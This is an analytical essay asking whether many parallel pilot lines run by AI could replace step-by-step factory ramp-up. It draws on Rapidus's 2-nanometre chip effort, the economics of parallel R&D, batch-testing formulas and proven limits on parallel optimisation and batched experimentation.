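# Can many pilot lines run at once replace slow, step-by-step factory ramp-up?

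## The case for a slow ramp-up and the parallel reply

Ramp-up is the period between a factory's first output and the point where it reaches its planned volume, quality and cost. For a new manufacturing process, ramp-up often takes years and follows years of development. Much of that time goes to trials, in which engineers change something, run material through the process, measure the output and use the results to decide what to change next. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that new kinds of factory will arrive slowly, however clever their designers are, because these trials have to be done one after another. Others reply that an AI-directed effort could run hundreds of small production lines at once and finish far sooner.

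### One chip, from laboratory to factory

Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022, is a useful case. Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) reports that it has $15 billion in state backing and no manufacturing track record. It wants to make "2-nanometre" chips, the newest generation in volume production, though the name no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. The laboratory sample came from IBM, which showed a test chip of this generation in 2021 and later became Rapidus's development partner.

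A sample proves that a product can be made, but not that the millionth copy will work. Engineers start to test that on a pilot line, a small production line where they develop and prove a process before full-scale manufacture. Rapidus broke ground on its chip factory in Hokkaido in September 2023 and finished the clean room in 2024. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, arrived that December and made its first exposure in April 2025, according to ServeTheHome's *Rapidus Starts 2nm Gate All Around Prototype Production at IIM-1*. The pilot line opened the same month, according to James (2026) in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. By July it had produced transistors that worked as intended.

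The next goal was a working cell of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside processors, by summer 2026. Bloomberg's sources say that Rapidus missed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. An SRAM cell needs six transistors and the wiring between them, and a processor can hold hundreds of millions of cells. If one transistor in a million is faulty, a test of a few hundred will probably find none, but a memory of 100 million cells will contain about 600. Such faults lower the yield, the share of units started that come out working.

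The last step is the full factory, where Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month in about a year, with full-scale production in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. That is about a fourfold rise in wafers, so if yield, the share of chips that work, doubled over the same months, the supply of working chips would grow about eightfold. Company representatives say that production will start on time, between October 2027 and March 2028. Nikkei's reporting, relayed in UDN's *Rapidus出師不利*, confirms that date only for the standard chip. The high-performance version for AI has slipped to April 2028 or later, and particles in the clean room are making it hard to raise the yield.

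Unit costs and defects usually keep falling after a factory starts running. A learning curve tracks this fall as cumulative production grows, and the learning rate is the percentage fall with each doubling of cumulative production. Solar panels are a standard example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, reports that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. These figures imply a learning rate of roughly 27%.

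The trials themselves need a few terms of their own. A round is a set of trials that engineers design before they see any result from that set. Batch size is the number of trials in a round, and cycle time runs from the start of a trial to a result that can shape the next one. Rapidus handles wafers singly at every step of making the transistors and wiring. Its engineers can adjust one wafer, inspect it and, if the change worked, apply it to all the wafers that follow, as the company explains in a press release that TechPowerUp reprinted. Each adjusted wafer is then a round with a batch size of one, and nobody has to wait for a full load before learning the answer. (Batch size counts different trials. A furnace with a hundred wafers inside, all under the same settings, is running one trial.)

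Serial depth is the smallest number of rounds a problem needs, however many trials each round holds. If an engineer has to find the best of 60 etching times and nothing else is in doubt, she can try all 60 at once, and the serial depth is one. A wiring fault that shows up only after the transistors work adds a round, and so does any further fault that shows up only after the wiring is fixed.

### The serial argument

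Multiply serial depth by cycle time and the product is the shortest time in which anyone can finish:

T ≥ D × c

Here T is the total time, D the serial depth and c the shortest cycle time that physics allows. If a trial takes six weeks and the problem needs twelve rounds, development takes at least 72 weeks. Better engineers waste fewer rounds, and better software may eliminate wasted rounds entirely, but neither can shorten development below 72 weeks. Running a thousand trials in every round wouldn't lower this minimum either, because D is already the number of rounds needed when each round can include any number of trials.

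Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar mathematical point about AI that improves AI. If each generation of improvement takes a fixed time, growth cannot become infinite within a finite period, no matter how large the improvements get. That would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero, which furnaces and chemical reactions prevent on a pilot line.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists what would hold them back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and physical law. Cells and animals run at their own pace, and he says the same of hardware and materials science. Many experiments also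 have to be done in sequence, because each builds on the last.

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold acceleration. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years into one. These views are consistent because he treats serial time as a delay at the start. Experiments have a "latency" and need a certain "irreducible" number of repetitions, after which a great deal of work may be possible in parallel. His reasoning therefore supports both sides of the dispute about factories. He also expects intelligence to find ways around some of the limits, such as by inventing cell-based tests that replace slow animal experiments. The equivalent on a pilot line would be a sensor that detects a fault ten steps into the process instead of on the finished wafer, which cuts the cycle time.

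Amodei himself says these figures are guesses, and he made them about biology. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts even the limits, and asks how anyone could be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided. That is a fair challenge to any particular estimate of D or c, but it doesn't change the inequality.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues more forcefully, rejecting the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything by improving itself inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that skill comes from practice on real problems, which only "arduous interaction with the real world in serial time" can supply. In his view, more efficient learning does not help where the relevant data does not exist, and neither does simulation, because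 a system that has never done the real task cannot tell whether it is getting better at it. He points to a well-known programming benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also doubts that an AI could design a superior drone from start to finish without seeing its first prototypes crash.

Reed is writing about AI capabilities, doesn't discuss factory ramp-up, and calls part of his case a guess. Applied to a pilot line, his argument is a strong reason not to replace physical trials with simulation, but a much weaker reason to run those trials one after another. Crashing a thousand drones in one afternoon also tests them in the real world, and Reed's own route to better AI, deployment across the whole economy, is highly parallel. The trials have to be sequential only if later ones depend on earlier results, which has to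 be established from the details of the process in question.

### The parallel reply

Someone who makes the parallel reply can accept that trials must be physical and that T cannot fall below D × c. The two sides disagree about how close today's factories come to that minimum.

Quite possibly they are nowhere near it. On a present-day pilot line, someone has to design each trial, supervise it, interpret the measurements and share the findings. Skilled people are scarce, so a company runs only the handful of trials it can keep track of and learns a little from each. AI of the kind Amodei describes would remove that limit. It could plan thousands of trials together without duplication, supervise them day and night, and compare all the results within minutes of the last measurement. A company could then buy physical trials in bulk. Amodei adds in a footnote that AI could also learn more from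 a first round of trials, so that the second can focus on the questions that matter.

The possible saving is large. Suppose the development programme of twelve six-week rounds needed twelve only because its batches were small, and its true serial depth is four. Suppose too that meetings, analysis and waiting for a decision take up two of the six weeks. Large batches and instant analysis would then cut the total from 72 weeks to 16. If the serial depth really is twelve, the same changes would remove only those two weeks from each round, and the programme would still take 48 weeks. The saving therefore depends mostly on which case a real process resembles. Rapidus's long wait for a working memory cell fits either case, since it may come from faults hidden behind other faults or from a newcomer with a single plant running too few trials.

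*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the most developed version of the reply. It argues that where physical experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on designing the most useful ones and analysing the data. People managed by AI would run more experiments, often in parallel, and robots would later take over. The paper concedes that some experiments have to run in series, that research needs pilot plants and other equipment, and that researchers working at the same time tend to get in each other's way. This last problem is a parallelism penalty, meaning that progress increases by a smaller factor than the amount of simultaneous effort.

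To compensate for physical obstacles, the paper requires ten times more AI research effort than its simple model does. It also notes that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest ones need not hold back the total. This reply is reasonable for the economy at large but weak for a single factory. More research effort does not offset the minimum time set by the number of rounds and the length of each cycle, and the averaging argument does not apply to a chip, because one bad step out of hundreds is enough to ruin it.

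The best-known forecasts of very fast physical growth are based instead on existing technology. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how quickly robots could build more robots and the factories to make them. Assuming today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI labour, they get a doubling time of about a year. They say that most factories take one to two years to build, though very ambitious projects have taken less than one, and that building them in weeks would cost far more and probably require new technology. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets a similar doubling time using American production methods from 2017, with no new technology or research.

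Both forecasts describe copying processes that already work. Binder's technical companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, treats construction time as a pure delay between putting in money and materials and getting finished capacity. His central case allows half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. A new plant in this model delivers its full output as soon as it is built, so there is no ramp-up to shorten. Binder grants that early delays may be longer while builders are learning automated construction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation that leaves out factory construction time, in which a robot pays for itself in less than six months.

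Assuming a known process is reasonable for steel, concrete or electric motors, but not for a company in Rapidus's position. Samsung began producing 2-nanometre chips in 2025, but Rapidus could not learn how to make them just from knowing that Samsung had.

### Four things that "parallel" can mean

"Hundreds of pilot lines" could mean lines that each test a different recipe, or copies that all run the same one. "Parallel effort" can also mean that stages of a project overlap, or that rival firms pursue the same goal. Evidence that one of these saves time is not evidence that the others do.

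The parallel reply is mostly about testing many candidates at one stage. For example, Rapidus might send fifty versions of an etching step through its line together. This cuts the number of rounds, at best to the serial depth. The relevant evidence comes from the mathematics of search and from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots run them in a closed loop.

Copying a line raises output. Engineers call adding identical small units numbering-up and building a larger unit scaling-up. Copies also reveal rare faults sooner. A defect that affects one wafer in 10,000 appears about once in seven weeks on a line making 6,000 wafers a month, but about twice a day across a hundred such lines. But if contamination comes from the layout of the clean room, a hundred copies of the room will have it too. Every copy also needs its own machines and consumables, the materials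 and parts that a process uses up, such as photoresist, gas and filters. A new supplier of any of these has to pass qualification, the testing a factory does before relying on a supplier, material or tool.

Rapidus already overlaps stages that normally follow one another. In October 2026 it announced partnerships with 17 companies to help customers design chips for a process that, if Bloomberg's sources are right, still lacked a demonstrated memory cell. The boldest form of overlap is at-risk manufacturing, in which a company builds capacity or makes product before it knows whether the product works or will win approval. Overlap removes the waiting between stages but does not change the rounds within each stage. It also wastes work when an early stage turns out differently from the plan, and crash programmes can show how often that happens.

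TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are all working independently at the same frontier. A chip buyer needs only one of them to succeed, so the date that matters to the buyer is when the first firm does. Japan's government is funding Rapidus in particular, so the date that matters to it is when Rapidus succeeds. Firms also learn from one another's experience, which is called spillover, but they keep many results secret and so repeat each other's failures. A single AI-directed effort could share every result on the day it came in. It would also lose some of the variety that rivals bring, because lines directed by one system can all make the same mistake.

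## The economics of testing candidates together or one by one

Economists studied how many candidates to test at once long before anyone proposed an AI-directed pilot line. Much of the early work came from RAND, a research institution that studied development policy for the US Air Force. The Air Force often had to choose between backing one design for a new aircraft and paying for several rival designs until it knew more. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for several designs is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell beforehand which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

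Nelson illustrated the point in a 1961 article with an imaginary fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the example again. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes one design, choosing a poor one only if it has no good one.

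With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million at the start, but the chance that both designs are poor is only 36%, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. Each prototype after the second still saves time but raises the expected cost. On Nelson's figures, a third saves about four months for about $3 million, while a fifth saves about a month and a half for more than $7 million. If a month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are best. The project takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force builds, because even a good design needs 20 months as a prototype and 20 more to finish.

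A new chip process fits the first two of these conditions better than the third, since a pilot line needs many of the same machines as the factory. RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* adds the condition that early work must remove much of the uncertainty, which is doubtful for a ramp-up. In a comment printed with Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), Scherer reported that weapons developers usually found out early whether a design could work at all, but learned its reliability and operating cost only late. Yield and unit cost, the main concerns of a ramp-up, are more like reliability than feasibility.

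### Spreading the trials over a few rounds

Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer added the option of building one prototype, abandoning it if it is poor, and then building another. With up to three attempts, this option has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than any of the simultaneous plans, but an expected time of 65.7 months.

A planner can also combine the two methods by running several trials together and starting more only if they all fail. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of trials for a case in which each trial takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and he discounted future income at 6% a year. He also assumed that failed trials teach nothing, so the only reason to delay a trial is that an earlier success might make it unnecessary.

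If every trial has to run in the first year, the best number of trials is 108. With two yearly rounds it is 87 per round, and with four it is 66. A second round raises the expected profit substantially, but a third and fourth add little. The expected time rises from 1 year with one round to 1.42 years with two, 1.70 with three and 1.92 with four.

Those times make the single round look better than it is, because they run only until the first success or the end of the plan. A single round of 108 trials has about a one-in-three chance of ending without a success, compared with 7% for four rounds. An effort that has to succeed, such as a factory that a government has already paid for, would need another round after such a failure. It can therefore make sense to keep some trials for a second round, even with hundreds of pilot lines available.

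### The best size for a batch

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) gives a formula for the cheapest mix of parallel and sequential testing. An engineer has N candidates, exactly one of which is right, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round adds a delay cost of d, however many tests it contains. Both are sums of money here, whereas c and D in the serial argument stood for cycle time and serial depth. The engineer tests one batch per round, starting with the most likely candidates, and stops when she finds the right one.

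The formula comes from comparing the expected saving from postponing a test with the expected cost. Suppose that all candidates are equally likely to be right, and that she moves one from a batch of s candidates to the next batch, which holds t. If one of the other s − 1 candidates in the earlier batch is right, she never has to test the one she moved, and saves c. If the one she moved is right, she pays d for an extra round and tc to test the t candidates that now share its batch. The expected saving equals the expected cost when (s − 1)c = d + tc. If we ignore the 1, which hardly matters in a large batch, each batch should have d/c fewer candidates than the one before it.

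Counting back from an empty last batch, the sizes are 0, d/c, 2d/c and so on. They have to add up to N, so n(n − 1)d/2c = N, where n is the number of batches. Solving for n gives the formula:

n = integer part of [1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d)]

This count includes the empty batch, so the engineer runs at most n − 1 rounds. When the expression in brackets is not a whole number, the last batch instead holds a few leftover candidates.

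If there are 100 equally likely candidates and a round of delay costs as much as ten tests (d = 10c), the expression is 1/2 + √20.25, or exactly 5, and the real batches hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 candidates. The engineer has a 60% chance of needing the second round, 30% the third and 10% the fourth, so the expected time is 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2 rounds. The expected number of tests is 40 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 65. The total expected cost is 65c for tests plus 20c for delay, or 85c.

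| Plan for 100 candidates | Expected tests | Expected rounds | Cost if d = 10c | Cost if d = 100c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | about 50 | about 50 | about 556c | about 5,100c |
| Batches of 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 65 | 2 | 85c | 265c |
| All at once | 100 | 1 | 110c | 200c |

Compared with testing one candidate at a time, the four batches save about 48 rounds and require about 15 extra tests. That is a very good trade-off, and it supports the case for parallel lines wherever factories actually test one candidate at a time. Going from four batches to one requires another 35 tests and saves only one more round.

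If delay costs ten times as much, so that d = 100c, the formula gives n = 2, which means one real batch of 100. The extra 35 tests are now worth paying for. Raising the cost of delay further changes nothing, because the engineer is already using a single round. An AI-directed effort with unlimited money and an urgent deadline would therefore finish about twice as fast as one with an ordinary budget and deadline.

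When tests are expensive, it makes more sense to run them in sequence, since a large batch is bound to include tests that an earlier result would have made unnecessary. If a test costs as much as a round of delay, the best plan has 14 batches and takes about five rounds on average. When tests are slow, larger batches make more sense because each extra round means a longer wait. Loch and colleagues point to drug discovery, where new methods made it far cheaper to make and test a compound. Firms that had tested perhaps 5 to 10 compounds in a round went on to test hundreds or thousands.

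Faster tests have the opposite effect on batch size. If the engineer with 100 candidates makes each round ten times shorter, so that d falls from 10c to c, her best plan again has 14 batches. On average, she now needs about 55 tests instead of 65, and about five short rounds, which together last about half as long as one of the old ones. Shorter rounds save her both time and tests, whereas larger batches would save time only by using more tests. Loch and colleagues call this "fast-sequential" testing and cite carmakers, who used computer simulation to cut the wait for some results to almost nothing.

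The number of rounds also depends on the number of candidates. With d still at 10c, a list of 10,000 candidates is best tested in 45 batches, which takes about 15 rounds on average. A list 100 times as long therefore takes seven or eight times as many rounds, unless delay is so expensive that testing the whole list at once is cheaper.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, found that batches should grow over time instead of shrinking. With 60 approaches, each having a 5% chance of success, and six periods to try them in, the cheapest schedule was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The two results differ mainly because Scherer's planner has a deadline and loses nothing by using all the time before it, so she leaves most of the trials until late in the hope of never needing them. When he held the expected time constant instead, the best schedules in his numerical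 experiments had batches that shrink slightly. The exact pattern matters little in either case. His best six-period schedule was only 3.3% cheaper than running ten trials in every period.

The effect of noise is harder to judge, because a noisy test sometimes rejects the right candidate or passes a wrong one. In the working paper, Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999) concluded that noise makes parallel testing more attractive, because engineers learn less between rounds and so need more rounds. In the published abstract, they conclude that noise makes parallel testing less attractive. A calculation in the working paper's appendix supports the published conclusion, since each extra noisy test costs the same but removes less uncertainty.

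The working paper also rules out testing the same candidate several times in one round, an obvious way to deal with noise. If wafers vary at random, averaging over 25 with the same recipe cuts the random error to a fifth. Noise is therefore a good reason to run many copies of a trial side by side, but not to put more recipes into a round. The copies will not reveal an error they all share.

### Candidates that nobody has listed

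The engineer with 100 candidates starts with a complete list, but Klein, who also worked at RAND, thought that military developers rarely had one. Drawing on about fifty case studies, he argued that bridge builders need to choose well among known alternatives, while fighter developers must first find good ones. Of six fighters he and his colleagues studied, four ended up with different engines from those planned and five needed extensive airframe changes. Of 24 weapons projects begun after the Second World War, only three kept their first choice of engine.

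Scherer thought Klein exaggerated. In his comment he guessed that less than 30% of the overruns in time and cost came from technical problems that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. One of the fighters changed engines partly because a higher-priority aircraft needed the first choice, and the fighter's developers had known from the start that they might use any of four engines. Klein replied that the right decision usually looks obvious afterwards.

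This disagreement affects whether parallel pilot lines could replace a step-by-step ramp-up. If Scherer was right, a more careful planner could put most of the eventual solutions on the first list of candidates, and large batches would test them early. If Klein was right, developers will think of many solutions only after seeing earlier results, so a large first batch cannot include them. Klein observed that in materials, the field closest to a chip process, developers made nearly all their progress by trial and error. That would allow big batches of known materials, but it also means that theory gives little help in choosing the candidates.

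Scherer also warned that too many alternatives can overwhelm the people choosing among them, and said he had seen this happen. AI would help most directly with this problem, because comparing a thousand results is mostly analysis.

Another assumption is that one candidate on the list works. If none does, the engineer with four batches tests all four and spends 140c before she finds out. If she tests everything at once, she finds out after one round and 110c, so doubt about the list is a reason for larger batches. It is also a reason to include very different approaches, as US officials did in the atomic bomb project when they backed five ways of making fissionable material. Rapidus knows from IBM's test chip that transistors of this kind can work, but not whether any recipe on its list will produce them with a high yield.

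The model also assumes that a failed test rules out one candidate and gives no information about the rest, which is seldom true of a setting such as temperature. Suppose the 100 candidates are temperatures in ascending order, and yield rises to a single peak and then falls. The engineer can try every tenth temperature from the 10th to the 90th, find the best of those nine, and then test the untried temperatures on either side of it. This takes two rounds and at most 28 tests, compared with an expected 65 for the four batches. *Sequential Testing of Product Designs* (Erat and Kavadias, 2008) studies the case where one result gives information about similar designs. In its model, the best plan is to explore first and then look for a design that is good enough.

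Learning of this kind reduces the number of tests more than it reduces the time. The engineer could still have tried all 100 temperatures in one round, because she knew what they were. But a failure may give her the idea for a design that nobody had thought of, such as a new layer to stop a metal from spreading into the silicon. She cannot test that layer until she has seen the failure, however many pilot lines she has.

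### Chains and independent parts

Most new processes involve more than one problem. Suppose a process has six steps with ten possible settings each, and engineers can judge a step only once all the earlier steps work. They can try all ten settings of the first step together, then all ten of the second, and so on, which takes six rounds and 60 tests. If they learn which setting works only at the end of each round, adding more lines will not reduce the number of rounds below one per step.

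They can avoid this minimum if they know all the settings in advance. Loch and colleagues note in their appendix that when delay is expensive enough, it is worth testing dependent problems together by trying every combination. For the six steps, this would take one round of a million tests. A compromise is to solve the steps two at a time, in three rounds of 100 tests each. This halves the time but takes 300 tests instead of 60, which would be a reasonable trade for anyone with a hundred lines. Solving three steps at a time takes two rounds of 1,000 tests each.

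So hundreds of lines could shorten a chain like this one considerably, but saving each further round takes many more tests. Search theory also places broader limits on how far larger batches can replace rounds. The calculation depends on having a list of candidate settings for every step. If the fifth step has a fault that nobody has seen before, there are no settings for it to combine with the others.

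If the same six steps don't depend on one another, the engineers can run all 60 tests in a single round. Loch and colleagues call such a design modular, meaning that each part does one job and engineers can test it separately. As a modular design gains parts, the tests for each part add up, but the delay hardly grows. In a chain, the number of tests and the delay both grow in proportion to the number of links. In an integral design, where every part affects every other, engineers have to find the whole set of parts together, so the number of combinations grows exponentially.

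They borrow an example from the economist Herbert Simon, who got it from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need to test about half of the 100 to the tenth power possibilities. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials separately and needs only about 500 tries. On a pilot line, measurements made during the process can provide the same kind of information as the clicks. If the width of an etched line reliably predicts whether the finished transistor works, engineers can perfect the etching without waiting for the rest of the chip, and can work on other steps at the same time. A company could therefore save rounds by buying better measuring equipment as well as more lines.

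Loch and colleagues add that much of this benefit disappears if even one function of the product depends on all of its parts. Yield can be such a function. If heat from a late wiring step damages the transistors beneath the wiring, transistors that passed their own tests will fail in the finished chip, so engineers have to test the two steps together.

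## When larger batches cannot replace more rounds

How many rounds a larger batch saves depends on how far its results narrow the search. The simplest case is a search for a threshold. Suppose a light-sensitive coating washes off a wafer completely only above a certain dose of light, and engineers want to find this dose to one part in 1,024 of the possible range. Each test shows whether the dose tried was above or below the threshold.

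With one test per round, they try the middle of the range, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Narrowing the range to 1/1,024 of its original width this way takes 10 rounds. With 31 evenly spaced doses per round, they divide the range into 32 parts and find which one contains the threshold. They then divide that part into 32 in a second round, which reaches the same precision because 32 × 32 = 1,024. To finish in one round, they would have to test all 1,023 boundaries at once.

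In general, m tests cut the range into m + 1 parts, and only one part survives the round. After r rounds the engineers have narrowed the range by a factor of (m + 1)ʳ. To reach one part in N, they need

r = log N / log(m + 1), rounded up.

| Tests per round | Parts after each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 32 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |

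The number of rounds therefore falls only with the logarithm of the batch size. Going from one test per round to 31 saves eight rounds and takes only 52 more tests. But every batch size from 31 to 1,022 takes two rounds, so a company with 31 lines would save no rounds in this example by building another 900.

### Many parameters at once

A threshold involves one parameter, whereas a manufacturing process has dozens or hundreds. Wan, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Think Global and Act Local* that the search space grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each parameter has only two settings, 10 parameters have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. With 1,000 lines, a company could try every combination of nine parameters in one round. Each additional parameter would double the number of lines needed.

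Fractional factorial designs, a standard tool of industrial statistics, avoid this explosion when the parameters act more or less independently. Suppose engineers want to know how temperature, pressure and gas flow affect yield. Trying every combination of low and high takes eight runs, but they can make do with four:

| Run | Temperature | Pressure | Gas flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | high |
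| 2 | high | low | low |
| 3 | low | high | low |
| 4 | high | high | high |

Each parameter is high in two runs and low in the other two. To measure the effect of temperature, the engineers compare the average yield of runs 2 and 4 with that of runs 1 and 3. Pressure and gas flow are each high once and low once in each pair, so their separate effects cancel out. The engineers can use the same four runs to measure the effects of pressure and gas flow.

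In this design, gas flow is high exactly when temperature and pressure are both high or both low. If yield rises because high temperature and high pressure work well together, the engineers will wrongly attribute the increase to gas flow. Larger designs reduce this risk. For ten parameters, 16 runs are enough to estimate the ten separate effects if there are no interactions. With 32 runs, interactions between pairs of parameters no longer distort those estimates. With 128 runs, engineers can also measure all 45 pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more parameters are negligible.

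This is one of the best uses for a hundred or so pilot lines, because a single round gives a fairly complete picture of ten parameters. But the round tests only two settings of each, so engineers learn which way to adjust them and usually need at least one more round to find out how far.

### Searches that need many rounds

For some searches, computer scientists have proved that larger batches hardly help. In their model, each round is a batch of queries, and each query tests one combination of settings. The answer gives the value of an objective there, such as the defect rate, and may also describe how steeply it rises or falls nearby. The main results are about convex problems, in which the defect rate forms a single bowl over all the settings. These are usually among the easier problems, because going downhill always leads towards the lowest point.

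Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, trace this work to the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski. In 1994 he proved that one type of convex problem requires a minimum number of rounds that grows roughly with the cube root of the number of settings. Extra queries per round reduce this minimum only logarithmically. He conjectured that the true minimum grows in direct proportion to the number of settings.

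Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved a similar result for a differently shaped search region. Suppose there are p settings and each round holds "polynomially many" queries, meaning a number that grows as a fixed power of p, such as p² or p³. For any method that uses r rounds, there is a convex problem on which the remaining error is at least

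1/(2√(r + 1)) − (r + ½) ln p / √p

in units of the steepest slope times the width of the region. When p is very large, the second term is negligible. The rest shrinks at the same rate as the error of a good method that makes one query per round, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The number of queries per round does not appear in the formula.

The proof uses a problem in which one fault hides the next. Balkanski and Singer divide the settings into r + 1 blocks, each with a secret pattern of high and low values. Each block has a penalty until the searcher matches its pattern, but the objective shows only the largest penalty. Small offsets make the first block's penalty the largest until she learns that block's pattern, then the second block's, and so on. Guessing later patterns in advance does little good. If a block has 10,000 settings, a random guess gets about 5,000 of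 them right, and the best of a million guesses gets only about 5,240. She therefore learns about one block per round, and after r rounds the last block is still hidden.

Diakonikolas and Guzmán extended the result to most kinds of convex problem, provided there are enough settings for the accuracy required. Unless the number of queries per round grows exponentially with the number of settings, a searcher needs nearly as many rounds as without parallelism. With exponentially many queries, the searcher could cover the whole space with a fine grid and pick the best point.

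More recent work has found the same obstacle in other problems. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) deals with objectives that can have several dips but never curve downwards too sharply. For any fixed batch size, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of rounds by 16 in the worst case. In *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling*, Kou and Wang (2026) use a similar construction with blocks to prove lower bounds on the number of rounds for a method of generating images and other data.

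These theorems still leave room for large batches. Diakonikolas and Guzmán note that parallel work is very useful for measuring the slope at a single point. An engineer with 200 settings, who can measure only the defect rate, needs 201 trials to estimate the slope in every direction: one at the current settings, and one for each setting with only that setting slightly changed. With 201 lines, she can run them all in one round instead of one after another. The theorems are about batches larger than this.

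They also need enormous numbers of settings to show that many rounds are necessary. With 1,000 settings, the second term in Balkanski and Singer's formula exceeds the first from the second round onwards, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any error remains after more than one round. With a million settings, it doesn't guarantee any after more than ten. The formula is therefore no evidence that a process with a few hundred settings needs dozens of rounds, though this doesn't prove that large batches would work on smaller problems.

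A real process resembles the worst case when engineers measure only the final yield and the worst fault hides the others. If short circuits ruin nearly every chip, engineers may run hundreds of trials without detecting a contaminant that would ruin a third of the rest. The resemblance is much weaker if they can measure each fault separately, as the burglar could with the clicking dials. It is also weaker if only a few settings matter, because a grid of trials covering them is then small enough to run. Balkanski and Singer mention another favourable case, where the objective is a sum of many simpler functions and searchers can work on several at once. Large batches also help against noise, because averaging over many queries reduces it even when they are run in few rounds.

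### Searches that need few rounds

Some problems that look hard need very few rounds. One is choosing a good set of items when each addition is worth less than the one before, as with sensors that cover overlapping areas. Balkanski and Singer report that until shortly before their paper, the best methods took a number of rounds proportional to the number of items. Newer methods take rounds proportional to the logarithm of that number.

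Another favourable case is the bandit problem, in which an experimenter makes T trials, each time picking one option from a fixed list without knowing the options' average payoffs. Her regret is the total payoff she loses by not picking the best option every time.

Suppose she can change her choices only between batches. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that with two options, about log₂(log T) batches are enough to achieve the best worst-case rate of regret. For a million trials, that is four batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends this result to more than two options, with a small loss. A stricter standard also requires low regret on easy problems, where one option is far better than the rest. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of batches proportional to log T does as well, up to a constant factor, as changing choices after every trial.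 For a million trials, log T is about 14, and she can't meet the stricter standard with many fewer batches than that.

A typical method tries every option the same number of times, drops those that are clearly worse and tests the rest in a larger batch. The batches grow because closely matched options take more trials to tell apart. In *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024), the formula for later batches gives sizes of about 1,000, 32,000 and 178,000 for a million trials. Loch and colleagues' batches shrink because their engineer pays for every test and each test is conclusive.

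So few rounds are enough because the experimenter can try every option from the start and uses later rounds only to decide how to divide her remaining trials among them. That describes a choice among fifty known etching recipes quite well, but not a search through a billion combinations of settings.

Regret is also an odd measure for a pilot line, where a few hundred ruined wafers may matter much less than the final recipe. *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale* (Che and Namkoong, 2023) studies how to pick the best option after a handful of rounds, and finds that extra rounds help only when the differences between options are about as large as the error in an option's average after one round. Suppose yield varies randomly by 10 percentage points from wafer to wafer, and each recipe gets 100 wafers per round. The error in a recipe's average after one round is then about one point. A recipe that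 is 10 points better than the rest will stand out after one round, while one that is 0.1 points better will probably stay hidden after several. If the gap is about one point, extra rounds help because engineers can drop the weak recipes and give their wafers to the contenders.

*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies trials in which the available options can change each time and one result can give information about other options. It compares P machines working for T rounds with one machine running all P × T trials in sequence. The parallel machines do almost as well, apart from an initial loss in performance that grows in proportion to P. This comes close to supporting the case for parallel pilot lines, since a hundred machines would finish the same number of trials in a hundredth of the time.

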